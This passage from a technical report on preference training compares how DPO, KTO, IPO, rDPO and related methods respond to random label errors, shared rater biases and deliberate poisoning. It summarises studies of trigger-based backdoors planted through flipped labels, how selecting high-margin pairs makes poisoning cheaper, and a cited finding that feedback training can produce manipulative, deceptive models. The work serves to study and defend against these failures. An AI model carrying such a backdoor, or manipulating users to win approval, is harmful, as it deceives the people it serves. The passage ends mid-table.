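Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about an AI's behaviour, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. The model represented agreement and disagreement very differently for statements about "willingness to make acausal trades", and its accuracy held up well as more labels were flipped. These representations were much more similar for "desire to remove safety precautions", and accuracy fell at lower flip rates. The pattern was similar for all three losses.

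This result suggests that random label errors could increase the effect of shared bias, although Im and Li didn't test this. Length, lists and flattery are probably easier for a model to detect than a subtle error in a proof. If so, random label errors would obscure the raters' judgement of quality before they obscured their preference for these traits, and the traits would have more influence on what the model learns.

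### What happens when researchers flip labels

In 2024, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a task where a small model, GPT-2-large, wrote positive film reviews. The average reward was 0.99 with rDPO and 0.88 with DPO. Later papers used rDPO as a baseline, with mixed results.

Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in July 2026. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on chosen answers, then trained copies of it on preference pairs with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of rated dialogues, and TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-5 compared each trained model's answers with the fine-tuned model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

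| Method | HH-RLHF, 0% | 20% | 40% | TL;DR, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

As the label flip rate rose to 40%, DPO lost about 16 points on both HH-RLHF and TL;DR. rDPO lost 3.6 on HH-RLHF and 8.6 on TL;DR. Label smoothing helped little. IPO, which has a reputation for resisting bad labels, lost only 5.6 points on HH-RLHF but 17.2 on TL;DR, slightly more than DPO.

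Some of the gap between methods does not come from the added flips. On TL;DR, rDPO was already 13.7 points ahead of DPO before any labels were flipped. The original data also contain errors (Im and Li cite estimates of over 25% for HH-RLHF), and rDPO may have been correcting those. But rDPO also gives every pair more weight than DPO does, which could help even with perfect labels.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the flipped labels and used each one to pick the best of 20 answers. With Llama, the win rate fell by about 10 points on both datasets, less than it did with DPO. With a smaller Qwen model on HH-RLHF, it fell by 19.5 points, compared with 17.2 for DPO. Neither method's win rate consistently fell less in these results, which fits Zhou and colleagues' analysis.

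Nishimori and colleagues found much smaller differences with an instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size. On HH-RLHF, raising the flip rate to 40% lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6%. rDPO's win rate fell about as much, from 84.4% to 79.7%, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. The sigmoid loss's win rate fell less, from 85.8% to 82.1%.

Training length may explain part of the disagreement. Nishimori and colleagues trained on their preference data for only one pass. In a separate test, they trained small networks for 100 passes to pick the larger of two handwritten digits. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% under DPO's logistic loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% under the sigmoid loss. With unlimited data, networks trained with either loss would still have ranked the digits correctly, so these networks had probably memorised many of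 the wrong labels.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) reports less encouraging results for existing corrections. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with some labels flipped and compared it with a DPO model trained on the original labels. As the flip rate rose from 5% to 30%, Dr. DPO's win rate fell from 51% to 34% and rDPO's fell from 49% to 27%. ROPO, which combines a noise-aware loss with filtering, showed no such decline and won between 55% and 65% at every flip rate.

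These figures come from only 80 prompts, so each could be off by about 11 points. The comparison also has no result for plain DPO on the flipped labels, so we can't tell whether the corrections helped. The paper cites Park and colleagues for its rDPO baseline, but they developed a similarly named correction for length, so the baseline may not be Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' method.

None of these studies reports how imitation degrades when it trains on the same flipped labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tune a model on chosen answers, but only to produce the opponent. In theory, a 40% flip rate removes 80% of the improvement that imitation gets from the raters' choices. But that improvement is modest, and even with random labels the model would only learn to imitate an average answer from the dataset.

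### Is KTO more robust than DPO?

KTO's fading gradient and its preference for the majority's answer suggest that it should cope better with random errors. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, provide a test with imperfect machine labels. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations, using 500 labelled pairs, and then used it to label up to 50,000 more. The classifier was roughly 60% accurate on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and 75% on Nectar, another preference dataset.

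They then trained five models with each of four contrastive methods, including CPO. A language model compared the results with those from the same method using the original labels. The table gives average scores calculated from their win and tie rates, counting a tie as half a win. A score of 50 means the classifier's labels worked as well as the originals.

| Method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
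|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31 | 25 | 30 |
| KTO | 43 | 41 | 25 |
| CPO | 39 | 35 | 39 |
| IPO | 62 | 57 | 48 |

KTO lost less quality than DPO on HH-RLHF and Nectar but more on UltraFeedback, so its claimed robustness depends on the dataset. A learned classifier's errors also aren't random flips, because it probably mislabels similar answers in similar ways, like a rater with consistent biases. The study measured general quality rather than any particular trait, so it can't show which method learned more of those biases. It also didn't test fine-tuning on chosen answers.

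Galatolo and Beloucif's comparison with random labels casts doubt on their conclusion that IPO is the most robust of the four methods. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on the classifier's labels lost to IPO models trained on random labels more often than they won, at all five model sizes. IPO may seem robust to bad labels because it learns little even when the labels are good.

Label smoothing helped DPO here, unlike in Wang and colleagues' tests. With the smallest model on HH-RLHF, strong smoothing cut losses against the original labels from 63% to 33%. Most of the eliminated losses became ties, and wins rose only from 17% to 25%. This is what one would expect if smoothing mainly made the model learn less from its labels.

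### Why the votes cannot reveal a shared bias

All these experiments rely on researchers knowing which labels they flipped, or at least having better labels for comparison. When raters share a bias, the votes alone can't supply that knowledge. The proof by Ferrara and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gives each answer a true quality q and sets t to 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Rater k adds a personal bonus b to any answer with the trait, so the chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

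σ[(q₁ + b t₁) − (q₂ + b t₂)].

If we add any number c to the true quality of every answer with the trait and subtract c from every rater's bonus, the two changes cancel in each bracket, so the probability of every vote stays the same.

In the flattery example, raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time because it has a score advantage of 0.41. That advantage could combine a true value to users of 0.41 with no rater bias, a value of 0 with a bias of 0.41, or a value of −0.59 with a bias of 1. All three cases produce the same proportion of votes for flattery, so more votes of the same kind would not distinguish them. Any training method that uses only the votes, whether it contrasts outputs, imitates them or fits a reward model, will produce the same model in all three cases, and that model can be right in at most one.

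We can tell from the votes how raters differ, provided that shared comparisons link them. If one rater picks flattering answers 80% of the time and another picks them 50% of the time on the same pairs, their bonuses for flattery differ by 1.39. But we can't tell whether the first rater overvalues flattery or the second undervalues it. Each rater's deviation from the average also does less harm than the bias they share, because a language model isn't given the rater's identity and so can't reproduce individual deviations, but it can easily reproduce the average.

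Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the votes. In Ferrara and colleagues' method, the developer names the suspect trait, and the default is to keep it as common as it was in the reference model. This default also preserves any bias the reference model already had. The developer can instead set a target rate, or estimate the shared bias from a few judgements by people known to be free of it.

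### What noise correction does to a biased majority

A shared bias looks the same in the votes as a preference for quality, so a correction for random errors restores both. Suppose raters still prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, but a fifth of the labels then flip by accident, so that answer wins only 56% of the recorded votes. The reference model flatters 30% of the time, and answers differ only in whether they flatter. The table gives the calculated flattery rate at each method's optimum.

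| Method | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers (has no β) | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| cDPO, assuming 20% flips | 33.1% | 64.5% |
| DPO | 35.3% | 82.7% |
| rDPO or UDPO, assuming 20% flips | 39.1% | 96.1% |
| rDPO or UDPO, assuming 40% flips | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| Sigmoid loss | 100% | 100% |

Accidental flips partly mask the raters' bias, and rDPO restores it in full by correcting for them. At β = 0.1, this raises flattery from 83% to 96%. If the developer overestimates the flip rate, rDPO exaggerates the raters' preference. The sigmoid loss needs no estimate of the flip rate, and training with it always ends with the majority's choice.

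Label smoothing appears to help, but it weakens training toward everything the raters prefer, including quality. When score gaps are small, cDPO with an assumed flip rate of 20% acts much like ordinary DPO with β raised by two thirds. A developer who wanted less flattery and would accept a smaller gain in quality could raise β instead.

Cho, Ahn and Yun's method goes further and reverses labels that look wrong. If the margin the model gives a pair during training is strongly negative compared with other pairs, the method trains mostly towards the opposite label. This detects random flips moderately well. With 20% of the labels flipped, a flipped pair got a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. But with only 5% flipped, the method still put 26.5% of its total weight on reversal. Some of that may reflect errors already in the data.

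The authors acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors. A shared bias creates this problem during training. Once a model has learned to favour length, some of the labels that contradict this preference come from careful raters who chose the shorter, better answer. DPO gives these labels extra weight, but a method that reverses them would teach the model to pad its answers.

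## How easily do deliberately false labels steer each method?

Corrections for random errors assume that nobody chooses which labels are wrong, but a dishonest rater can. In the earlier example, someone on a labelling team wants the finished model to recommend a certain brand. If the reference model names the brand in 1% of its answers and the team rates 10,000 independent pairs of them, only about 200 pairs contain exactly one answer that names the brand. Honest raters don't care about the brand, so the answer naming it wins in about 100 of those pairs. If the dishonest rater turns 50 of its losses into wins, that answer wins in 75% of the 200 pairs, although only 0.5% of all labels are false.

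The table shows the share of answers that name the brand at each method's optimum. The calculation follows the flattery example and assumes that answers differ only in whether they name the brand.

| Method | Answers naming the brand |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 1.5% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, 16 draws | 14.9% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 11% |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 1 | 2.9% |
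| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 0.1 | 99.8% |
| KTO, equal weights | 100% |

The other 9,800 pairs don't counteract the false labels. But to reach 99.8%, DPO has to shift the brand's log-odds by 11 nats, and real training may stop well short of that.

### Why the effect of a flip is predictable

Reversing a label in DPO removes a push towards one answer and adds a push towards the other. In a pair with a margin of +2, the original push has a weight of 0.12 and the new one has a weight of 0.88. At a margin of −2 the two weights swap. They always add up to 1, because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, so the flip changes the pair's gradient by

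β × [∇log π(c) − ∇log π(r)],

where c is the answer originally labelled chosen and r the other one.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) applies this to log-linear policies, for which the bracket is the difference between the two answers' features. Each flip therefore shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the policy's parameters, and the vectors for several flips add up. An attacker who knows the features can predict the combined effect before training. But finding the smallest set of flips that produces a given policy is computationally hard in general, and Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of flips any successful attack needs.

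A defender can calculate the same vectors. Their lengths don't depend on which answer the label favours, so the defender can measure how much damage each pair could do without knowing whether anyone has falsified its label.

This predictability extends beyond DPO. Yang and colleagues derive it for linear reward models, and a similar calculation gives a fixed shift for IPO and for fine-tuning on chosen answers. KTO is the exception because the shift from changing a thumbs up to a thumbs down shrinks as the answer's log-ratio moves away from the reference point. In a full language model, the vectors change during training, so predictions made at the start are only approximate.

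Yang and colleagues also observe that a small β shortens each vector, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a given gradient. But a small β also weakens the honest pairs' gradients and lets the model move further from the reference for the same margin. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that poisoning Llama 2 7B worked better at lower β.

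### Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF?

In theory, DPO may be harder to steer than RLHF. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many pairs an attacker must add to an existing dataset to steer a model to a chosen target policy. They assume linear rewards, log-linear policies and an attacker who knows the whole set-up and can write a pair with any desired difference in features. Under these assumptions, the attacker needs at least κ times as many pairs against DPO as against RLHF, where κ tends to rise as the target moves further from the reference model. The researchers conclude that DPO is less susceptible than RLHF to attacks with distant targets.

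The result from Nika and colleagues depends heavily on an extra penalty, of strength λ, that they add to both methods' losses. Standard DPO has no such penalty, and the bound is vacuous when λ is zero. With λ at 1 and 10,000 honest pairs, the bound is still vacuous unless the target's parameters lie more than about 53 units from the reference model's, where each unit can change the log-odds between two answers by up to 2. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be vacuous but do not consider the condition for avoiding this restrictive in practice.

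The penalty also differs between the two methods, applying to the reward's weights in RLHF and to the change in the policy's weights in DPO. If both use the same features, the reward weights that produce a target policy are β times the change in policy weights. At β = 0.1, the same λ therefore penalises DPO 100 times as heavily, so the theorem's comparison of the methods partly reflects the difference in penalties.

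The best-known experimental comparison, by Pathmanathan and colleagues, suggests the opposite. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 42,537 of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. In some pairs, they reversed the label and added a trigger, a fixed piece of text, to the prompt. The attack succeeds if the model answers harmfully when a prompt contains the trigger. They report that altering only 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, was enough with DPO, whereas Rando and Tramèr had earlier needed to alter at least 4% with PPO.

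These percentages aren't comparable because Pathmanathan and colleagues selected the pairs in the 0.5% for their influence, using a DPO model trained on the clean data. When they picked pairs at random, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%. In their direct comparison, with 10% of pairs poisoned at random, the two methods performed similarly.

The 0.5% figure also makes the attack look somewhat easier than it is. The next table shows how much the trigger increased harmfulness after five passes through the data, as measured by a reward model trained on clean labels.

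| Model | 4%, random pairs | 0.5%, selected pairs | 1%, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.02 | 2.46 | 2.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.01 | 1.62 | 4.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.25 | 2.49 | 5.00 |

By this measure, an attacker who chooses which pairs to mislabel needs roughly 1% of them to match the effect of mislabelling 4% at random. GPT-4's ratings supported the headline result more strongly, and for Llama they gave equal values in the first two columns.

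The fixed-vector theory helps explain why selecting which pairs to reverse works. Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the pairs that the clean model had learned most confidently. In a log-linear model, a pair's margin measures how far its vector points in the direction that honest training moved the model. Reversing a high-margin pair therefore pushes the model most directly against that direction.

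In the earlier PPO work, choosing pairs by their reward gap gave no such gain. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward model makes it more robust to label flips on selected pairs. They also leave open whether a better way of selecting pairs would work against PPO, so its apparent resistance may not last.

Attacks without a trigger were far harder. Even when the researchers selected which pairs to change, they had to reverse 25% of the labels to match the effect of reversing 50% at random. The false labels in these attacks have to outweigh thousands of genuine labels about the same behaviour, whereas every label on prompts with a trigger is false.

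### The same poison under several objectives

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested five contrastive objectives on the same kind of poisoned data. Two of the objectives are new to this report: SimPO, which drops the reference model and adjusts for length, and SLiC-HF, which combines a hinge loss with imitation. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, with labels reversed on prompts that contained a trigger, then used a reward model to score helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the average of the two scores, in points.

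| Objective | Drop with the trigger | Change without the trigger, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |

IPO resisted the trigger best, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to its protection against over-fitting. But poisoning also changed IPO's behaviour on ordinary prompts more than any other method's, so IPO may have spread some of the effect to those prompts instead of preventing it. rDPO was barely better than DPO, probably because it assumes a single flip rate for all labels, while this attack made labels wrong whenever the trigger appeared and left the rest untouched.

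The choice of model mattered more than the choice among these objectives. In a related test, the researchers poisoned 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and trained 22 models with DPO. The average drop ranged from 13 to 33 points. Larger models were not consistently safer.

Fu and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on chosen answers, using a different attack. They rewrote some chosen answers in HH-RLHF to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and again added a trigger. The table gives the rise in the share of triggered answers that mentioned the intended subject, averaged over the four subjects.

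| Model | Poisoned fine-tuning on chosen answers | Poisoned DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.3 points | 42.5 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 96.7 points | 81.9 points |

In PoisonBench, imitation was much easier to poison than DPO, whereas the brand example at β = 0.1 gave the opposite ranking. Differences in what the attacker could change explain most of the conflict. In the brand example, the dishonest rater could only change labels, so the brand remained rare among the chosen answers. In PoisonBench, the attacker could rewrite the answers, so every poisoned chosen answer contained the target subject and imitation only had to copy it. DPO's optimum would also contain the subject, but the probability of mentioning it was very low at the start. A clean Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla in 5 of 8,552 test answers, and training probably ended before the probability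 had risen far enough.

An attacker who can write answers therefore threatens imitation most, while one who can only choose between existing answers should be able to steer a contrastive method at small β more easily than imitation. The prediction about choosing between existing answers rests on the calculation, because none of these experiments gave both methods the same falsified labels while leaving the answers unchanged. None of them poisoned rejection-sampling fine-tuning either.

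### Falsified thumbs up and down

Ordinary users can supply the votes that KTO learns from. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025) simulated a user who could write prompts and vote on the replies but not edit them. They used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of which promoted a false claim about an invented animal. The model picked the false claim in 5% of two-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterward, depending on how the simulated user worded the prompts.

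Guessing would give 50%, so the lower figure could mean the model had become uncertain. Open questions were a harder test. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% poisoned, the model still answered questions about the invented animal as it had before training. When Hillel and colleagues poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the model gave the false claim 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce and appeared in 60% of solutions after only 200 poisoned examples, perhaps because the model could already write it.

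The researchers repeated the two-choice test with DPO on the same data and describe the effect as comparable to KTO's. Their figure of 11% could be the final rate or the rise from the untrained model, but either way it is far below 51%. KTO looks easier to steer here, although one test with one model can't show whether the difference comes from the objective or its training settings. KTO tends to neglect labels that strongly contradict the model, but this gives little protection here because the model has learned nothing about an invented animal from honest votes.

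The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Training on 100 poisoned examples of false financial news among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that most honest feedback doesn't cancel the false signal because it is about other subjects, just as the 9,800 irrelevant pairs didn't protect against the brand.

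### Discarding the pairs that could do most harm

Yang, Xu and Lai turned their fixed-vector result into a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026). The defence ranks every pair by the length of its vector, which is β times the distance between the two answers' features, and doesn't try to identify false labels. Trim-K removes the K highest-ranked pairs, and Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight.

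For a log-linear policy and any set of at most K flips, they prove that Trim-K's gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

B + Kδ/(N − K),

where N is the number of pairs, δ is the longest vector left after trimming and B is the error from discarding honest pairs. If training stays within a bounded region, this also limits how far the finished policy can drift. The developer must supply K. Too low a value voids the guarantee, and too high a value throws away more good data.

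The guarantee does not prove that trimming beats plain DPO. With K flipped labels, plain DPO's gradient error is at most the sum of the lengths of the K longest vectors divided by N, and the paper's general upper limit on B alone is at least that large. Trimming helps when the true B is much smaller than that limit, which happens if the model would have learned roughly the same things from the discarded pairs as from the remaining ones.

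In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed 30% of 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes, and trained log-linear policies on sentence embeddings. When the attack reversed the highest-ranked pairs, plain DPO ended 0.155 nats from the policy trained on clean data, Soft-Trim-K 0.064 and Trim-K 0.018. Trim-K had discarded the same pairs the attack reversed, so its remaining gap comes almost entirely from training on 48,000 fewer pairs. A developer who trimmed as heavily with no attack would see about the same gap.

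Trimming helped less against a targeted attack that did not simply follow the ranking. With an added penalty for moving away from the reference model, it reduced the distance from 0.130 to 0.118. At attack budgets below 20%, the defence and its penalty could do more harm than good. The language-model attacks described above mostly used budgets between 0.5% and 10%, so the defence is least convincing at the most realistic budgets.

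### Dishonest raters and biased raters

The most useful poisoning result for understanding shared bias is that a few labels can matter if they agree with one another and little else in the data opposes them. Ordinary raters can create the same conditions without bad intent, for instance if they all like a phrase that appears in few pairs. *LLM Hypnosis* suggests that adding thousands of ratings on other subjects would not weaken the effect much. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trains models with repeated rounds of KTO on users' votes. It attributes manipulative behaviour to imperfect feedback and predicts that other training methods would produce it too.

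The percentages do not apply to real raters, because they don't choose their errors to do the most damage. A trigger keeps false labels on separate prompts from honest ones, whereas a taste for flattery sways raters on the same prompts where they judge quality. Selected attacks also reverse the pairs that a clean model separates most clearly, while bias mostly changes close decisions. If flattery adds 0.41 to an answer's score, the answer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% against an equally good rival, but only from 4.7% to 7% against one that is 3 points better.

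## What have experiments with biased raters found?

To study a shared bias, researchers need labels that favour a known trait. Some give simulated raters a chosen bias, some measure a bias that real raters already have, and others pair the trait with good answers. In most of these experiments, the trait became more common after training, sometimes far more common than in the chosen answers. The experiments tested DPO, PPO, best-of-N sampling and corrected versions of DPO. No study was designed to compare these methods with plain imitation of the chosen answers, although one happens to include a close comparison.

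### A planted taste for names

Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew every rater's bias. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and signed most answers with first names that published lists associate with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated raters then cast four votes on each pair. A vote depended on the gap between the two answers' original quality scores and on the rater's personal bonuses for women's names and for Black-associated names. Each bonus averaged about 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale. The raters broadly agreed about women's names, but a group of 20 was slightly biased against Black-associated names.

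A fifth of the pairs showed the same answer twice, signed with different names, so quality could not affect the vote. In those pairs, raters chose the answer with the woman's name about 72% of the time and the one with the Black-associated name about 67% of the time.

The table gives the probability that each model signed with a favoured name, before and after DPO with β at 0.1.

| Model | Women's names, before | After | Black-associated names, before | After |
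|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 96.4% | 51.7% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5% | 96.7% | 52.1% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.6% | 98.8% | 50.3% | 99.5% |

This is amplification in the strict sense as well as a rise. For each trait, 36% of the votes were on pairs where only one answer had the trait, and that answer won about 67% of the time. That works out to about 58% of the signed chosen answers carrying a favoured name. DPO's rate was roughly 40 percentage points higher.

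Even so, training stopped well short of the optimum. At β = 0.1, the optimum shifts the log-odds by ten times the score advantage, which is 9.5 nats for women's names and 7 for Black-associated ones. For one of the Qwen models, Ferrara and colleagues calculated that shifts of only 3.4 and 5.1 nats would restore an even split. Black-associated names had moved further despite having weaker support in the votes. One possible reason is that many of them begin with the same few word fragments, such as "La", so making one name more likely also makes the others more likely. The third of the raters who leaned the other way did not visibly limit the shift.

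The figures come from the probabilities the model assigns to all 89 names in the pool. Counting the names in generated answers would have been weaker evidence, because Latisha, Latonya and Latoya made up 87% of the DPO model's signatures. Ferrara and colleagues regrouped the names at random, and 22% of the regroupings showed a shift as large as the one in the generated answers.

### Did the reference model imitate the raters?

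Ferrara and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on the majority-chosen answers, but first replaced the name on each answer with one from a randomly picked group. They wanted a balanced starting point, so that any bias in the final model had to come from the preference stage. The reference model therefore never saw which names the raters liked. Its 50% result reflects that design, so comparing it with DPO's 96% doesn't test the effect of imitation.

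Nobody ran a model that imitated the chosen answers with their signatures unchanged. A perfect imitator would have signed with a favoured name about 58% of the time, or somewhat more if it copied only the majority's choices.

The same paper's experiment with real raters is more informative. On MultiPref, the reference model learned from the majority-chosen answers at their original lengths. With Qwen, its answers then averaged 289 tokens, and DPO on the individual votes raised the average to 385. The increase was 68 tokens with Llama and 82 with Mistral. But Ferrara and colleagues report neither the average length of the chosen answers nor the length of the models' answers before imitation. The results therefore support the claim that DPO, applied after one pass of imitation, made answers considerably longer than that pass alone, but not that it amplified the length bias in the data.

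### Why length grew and Markdown did not

Raters in MultiPref preferred the answer with Markdown in 73% of pairs where only one answer used it, and the longer answer in 73% of pairs with a clear difference in length. Yet DPO barely changed how often the models used Markdown. The rate rose from 58.3% to 61.8% with Qwen, a change smaller than the uncertainty across training runs, and from 56.0% to 56.7% with Llama. At the optimum for β = 0.1, a 73% preference would put Markdown in more than 99.9% of answers.

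Some of the difference comes from the data. Only 26% of the votes were on pairs where just one answer used Markdown, while 59% were on pairs that clearly differed in length, so DPO had less than half as many examples to learn from for Markdown as for length. Some of Markdown's wins may also be due to other common features of formatted answers, including length.

The result also depends partly on how Markdown was measured. Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the Markdown rate to the reference model's distribution of answer lengths, so that a method couldn't appear to reduce formatting just by producing shorter answers. The adjustment also removes any extra Markdown that came with longer answers.

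DPO did learn the raters' preference for Markdown, though. Ferrara and colleagues used each model's implicit rewards to predict held-out votes. The Qwen model was 6.6 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed in Markdown than on pairs that did not, as one would expect if it had picked up the preference. So the model had learned to score Markdown more highly without writing it much more often. A developer who looked only at the outputs would have missed this, and longer training might have made the preference visible in them.

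### Giving the bias its own number

Ferrara and colleagues propose a correction, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), that adds one learned number, b, for each trait the developer names. The loss replaces the margin m with m + b when only the chosen answer has the trait, and with m − b when only the rejected answer has it. It leaves m unchanged for all other pairs.

Suppose the trait wins 67% of mixed pairs and the answers are otherwise equally good. At the start of ordinary DPO, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so out of every 100 mixed pairs, 67 push the model towards the trait and 33 push it away with equal strength. If b is 0.7, the pairs that the trait wins get a weight of 0.33 and the pairs that it loses get 0.67. The total weight is then the same in both directions, so there is no net push to change how often the model uses the trait.

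BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift in names across the three models, and it moved the models about two thirds as far from the reference model as DPO did. It removed roughly half of the added length on MultiPref, where some of the extra words may have been useful.

How much of a shared preference is bias cannot be determined from the votes, so the loss does not ensure that b absorbs the preference instead of the model. In practice b absorbs it because b learns faster. When the model's learning rate was quadrupled in a test with Qwen, the share of bias removed fell from 93% to 72% for women's names and from 84% to 55% for Black-associated names.

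The method also needs a complete list of traits. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the gender of the name, the model still signed with a Black-associated name 98.6% of the time. The correction removed just 28% of the shift towards women's names, because the model had come to use names that belonged to both favoured groups.

### Why corrections for disagreement failed

Methods that handle disagreement among raters did much worse. Group-DRO does little about a bias that every group shares, and on MultiPref it produced slightly longer answers than DPO did.

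EM-DPO sorts raters into types, trains a separate model for each type and answers each prompt with one of those models. Ferrara and colleagues gave it the right number of types, three, but it put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters into one type. Women's names stayed at 92%. Black-associated names fell to 70%, mostly because EM-DPO sometimes answered with a model that had the opposite bias, so a user would still have got a biased answer from either model.

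Using raters' identities barely changed BA-DPO's results. A version with a separate b for each rater recovered their planted biases with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98, but its final models differed from those with a single shared b by only about 1 percentage point.

R-DPO, which corrects for length bias by penalising longer answers in the loss, removed 77% to 89% of the added length but left the model preferring the shorter answer. At its published strength, it shrank answers to 138 tokens and raised the Markdown rate to 70%, above ordinary DPO's 62% in the same set of runs. Lamparth and colleagues warn about this kind of substitution, in which suppressing one trait increases another.

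Ferrara and colleagues removed the bias after training, without using any raters. They had the biased DPO model answer new prompts, then made pairs by changing only the name in the signature. They trained on each pair in both orders, so the labels cancelled out and the model could learn only from a fixed offset in the loss. With a suitable offset, the model signed with women's names 50% of the time and with Black-associated names 47% of the time, and its judged quality barely changed.

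### A keyword that the raters did not like

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a trait, mentioning "AI", that spread even though the raters had no preference for it. They first trained a Qwen2.5-7B model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers for each prompt became a preference pair.

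When shown two answers with much the same content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in the training data, the keyword came with the better answers. In 41.2% of pairs only the chosen answer contained it, and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

On 500 test prompts, the keyword's rate rose from 19% to 100% with both PPO and DPO. Best-of-N sampling from the starting model raised the rate from 20% with one sample to 60% with sixteen.

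The 100% rate is clear amplification, because the keyword appeared in at least 41% of the chosen answers and probably in no more than 59%, if the most common kind of pair had it in neither answer. Best-of-16 sampling ended near the top of that range, so it shows a large rise but at most slight amplification.

Hahm and colleagues trained no model on the selected answers, so the 60% is not a result for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Reading it as one would make imitation look much safer than contrast. A model that imitated those answers perfectly would have reached about 60% after one round, but further rounds might have gone higher. The comparison also did not hold the methods to the same distance from the starting model. PPO, which has no contrastive loss on pairs, reached the same 100% as DPO, so contrast cannot be the only explanation.

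Sixteen draws would have allowed a much higher rate than 60%. The starting model used the keyword in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the trigger words and in 11.8% of its other answers. If those rates held for every prompt, at least one of the sixteen draws would contain the keyword almost always for prompts with the trigger words and 87% of the time for the rest. The reward model's scores evidently depended on other things too. In an extra experiment without the trigger, where quality and the keyword coincided on every kind of prompt, best-of-16 raised the rate from 45% to 97%.

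Better raters or a better reward model would not have solved the problem. Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection with four independent reward models, all of which preferred the version without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. The keyword still became more common, because the better answer usually contained it.

With PPO, two reward models built to resist such shortcuts kept the keyword rate to 59% and 67%, but the trained models beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third reward model, the keyword rate reached 100%, but the trained model beat the starting model over 90% of the time. If good answers without the keyword are rare, suppressing the keyword also suppresses some good answers.

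The starting model was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training would produce such a strong link. The experiment is best read as a near-extreme case of an irrelevant trait that correlates with quality.

### Bold text from a few hundred pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favor a format. They removed every pair containing that format from a filtered version of UltraFeedback, then added a small share of pairs in which the chosen answer was formatted and the rejected answer was the same text without the formatting. A 0.7% share is a few hundred pairs. The table shows how often a reward model trained on the mixture preferred the formatted version of an answer, with separate runs for bold text and lists.

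| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
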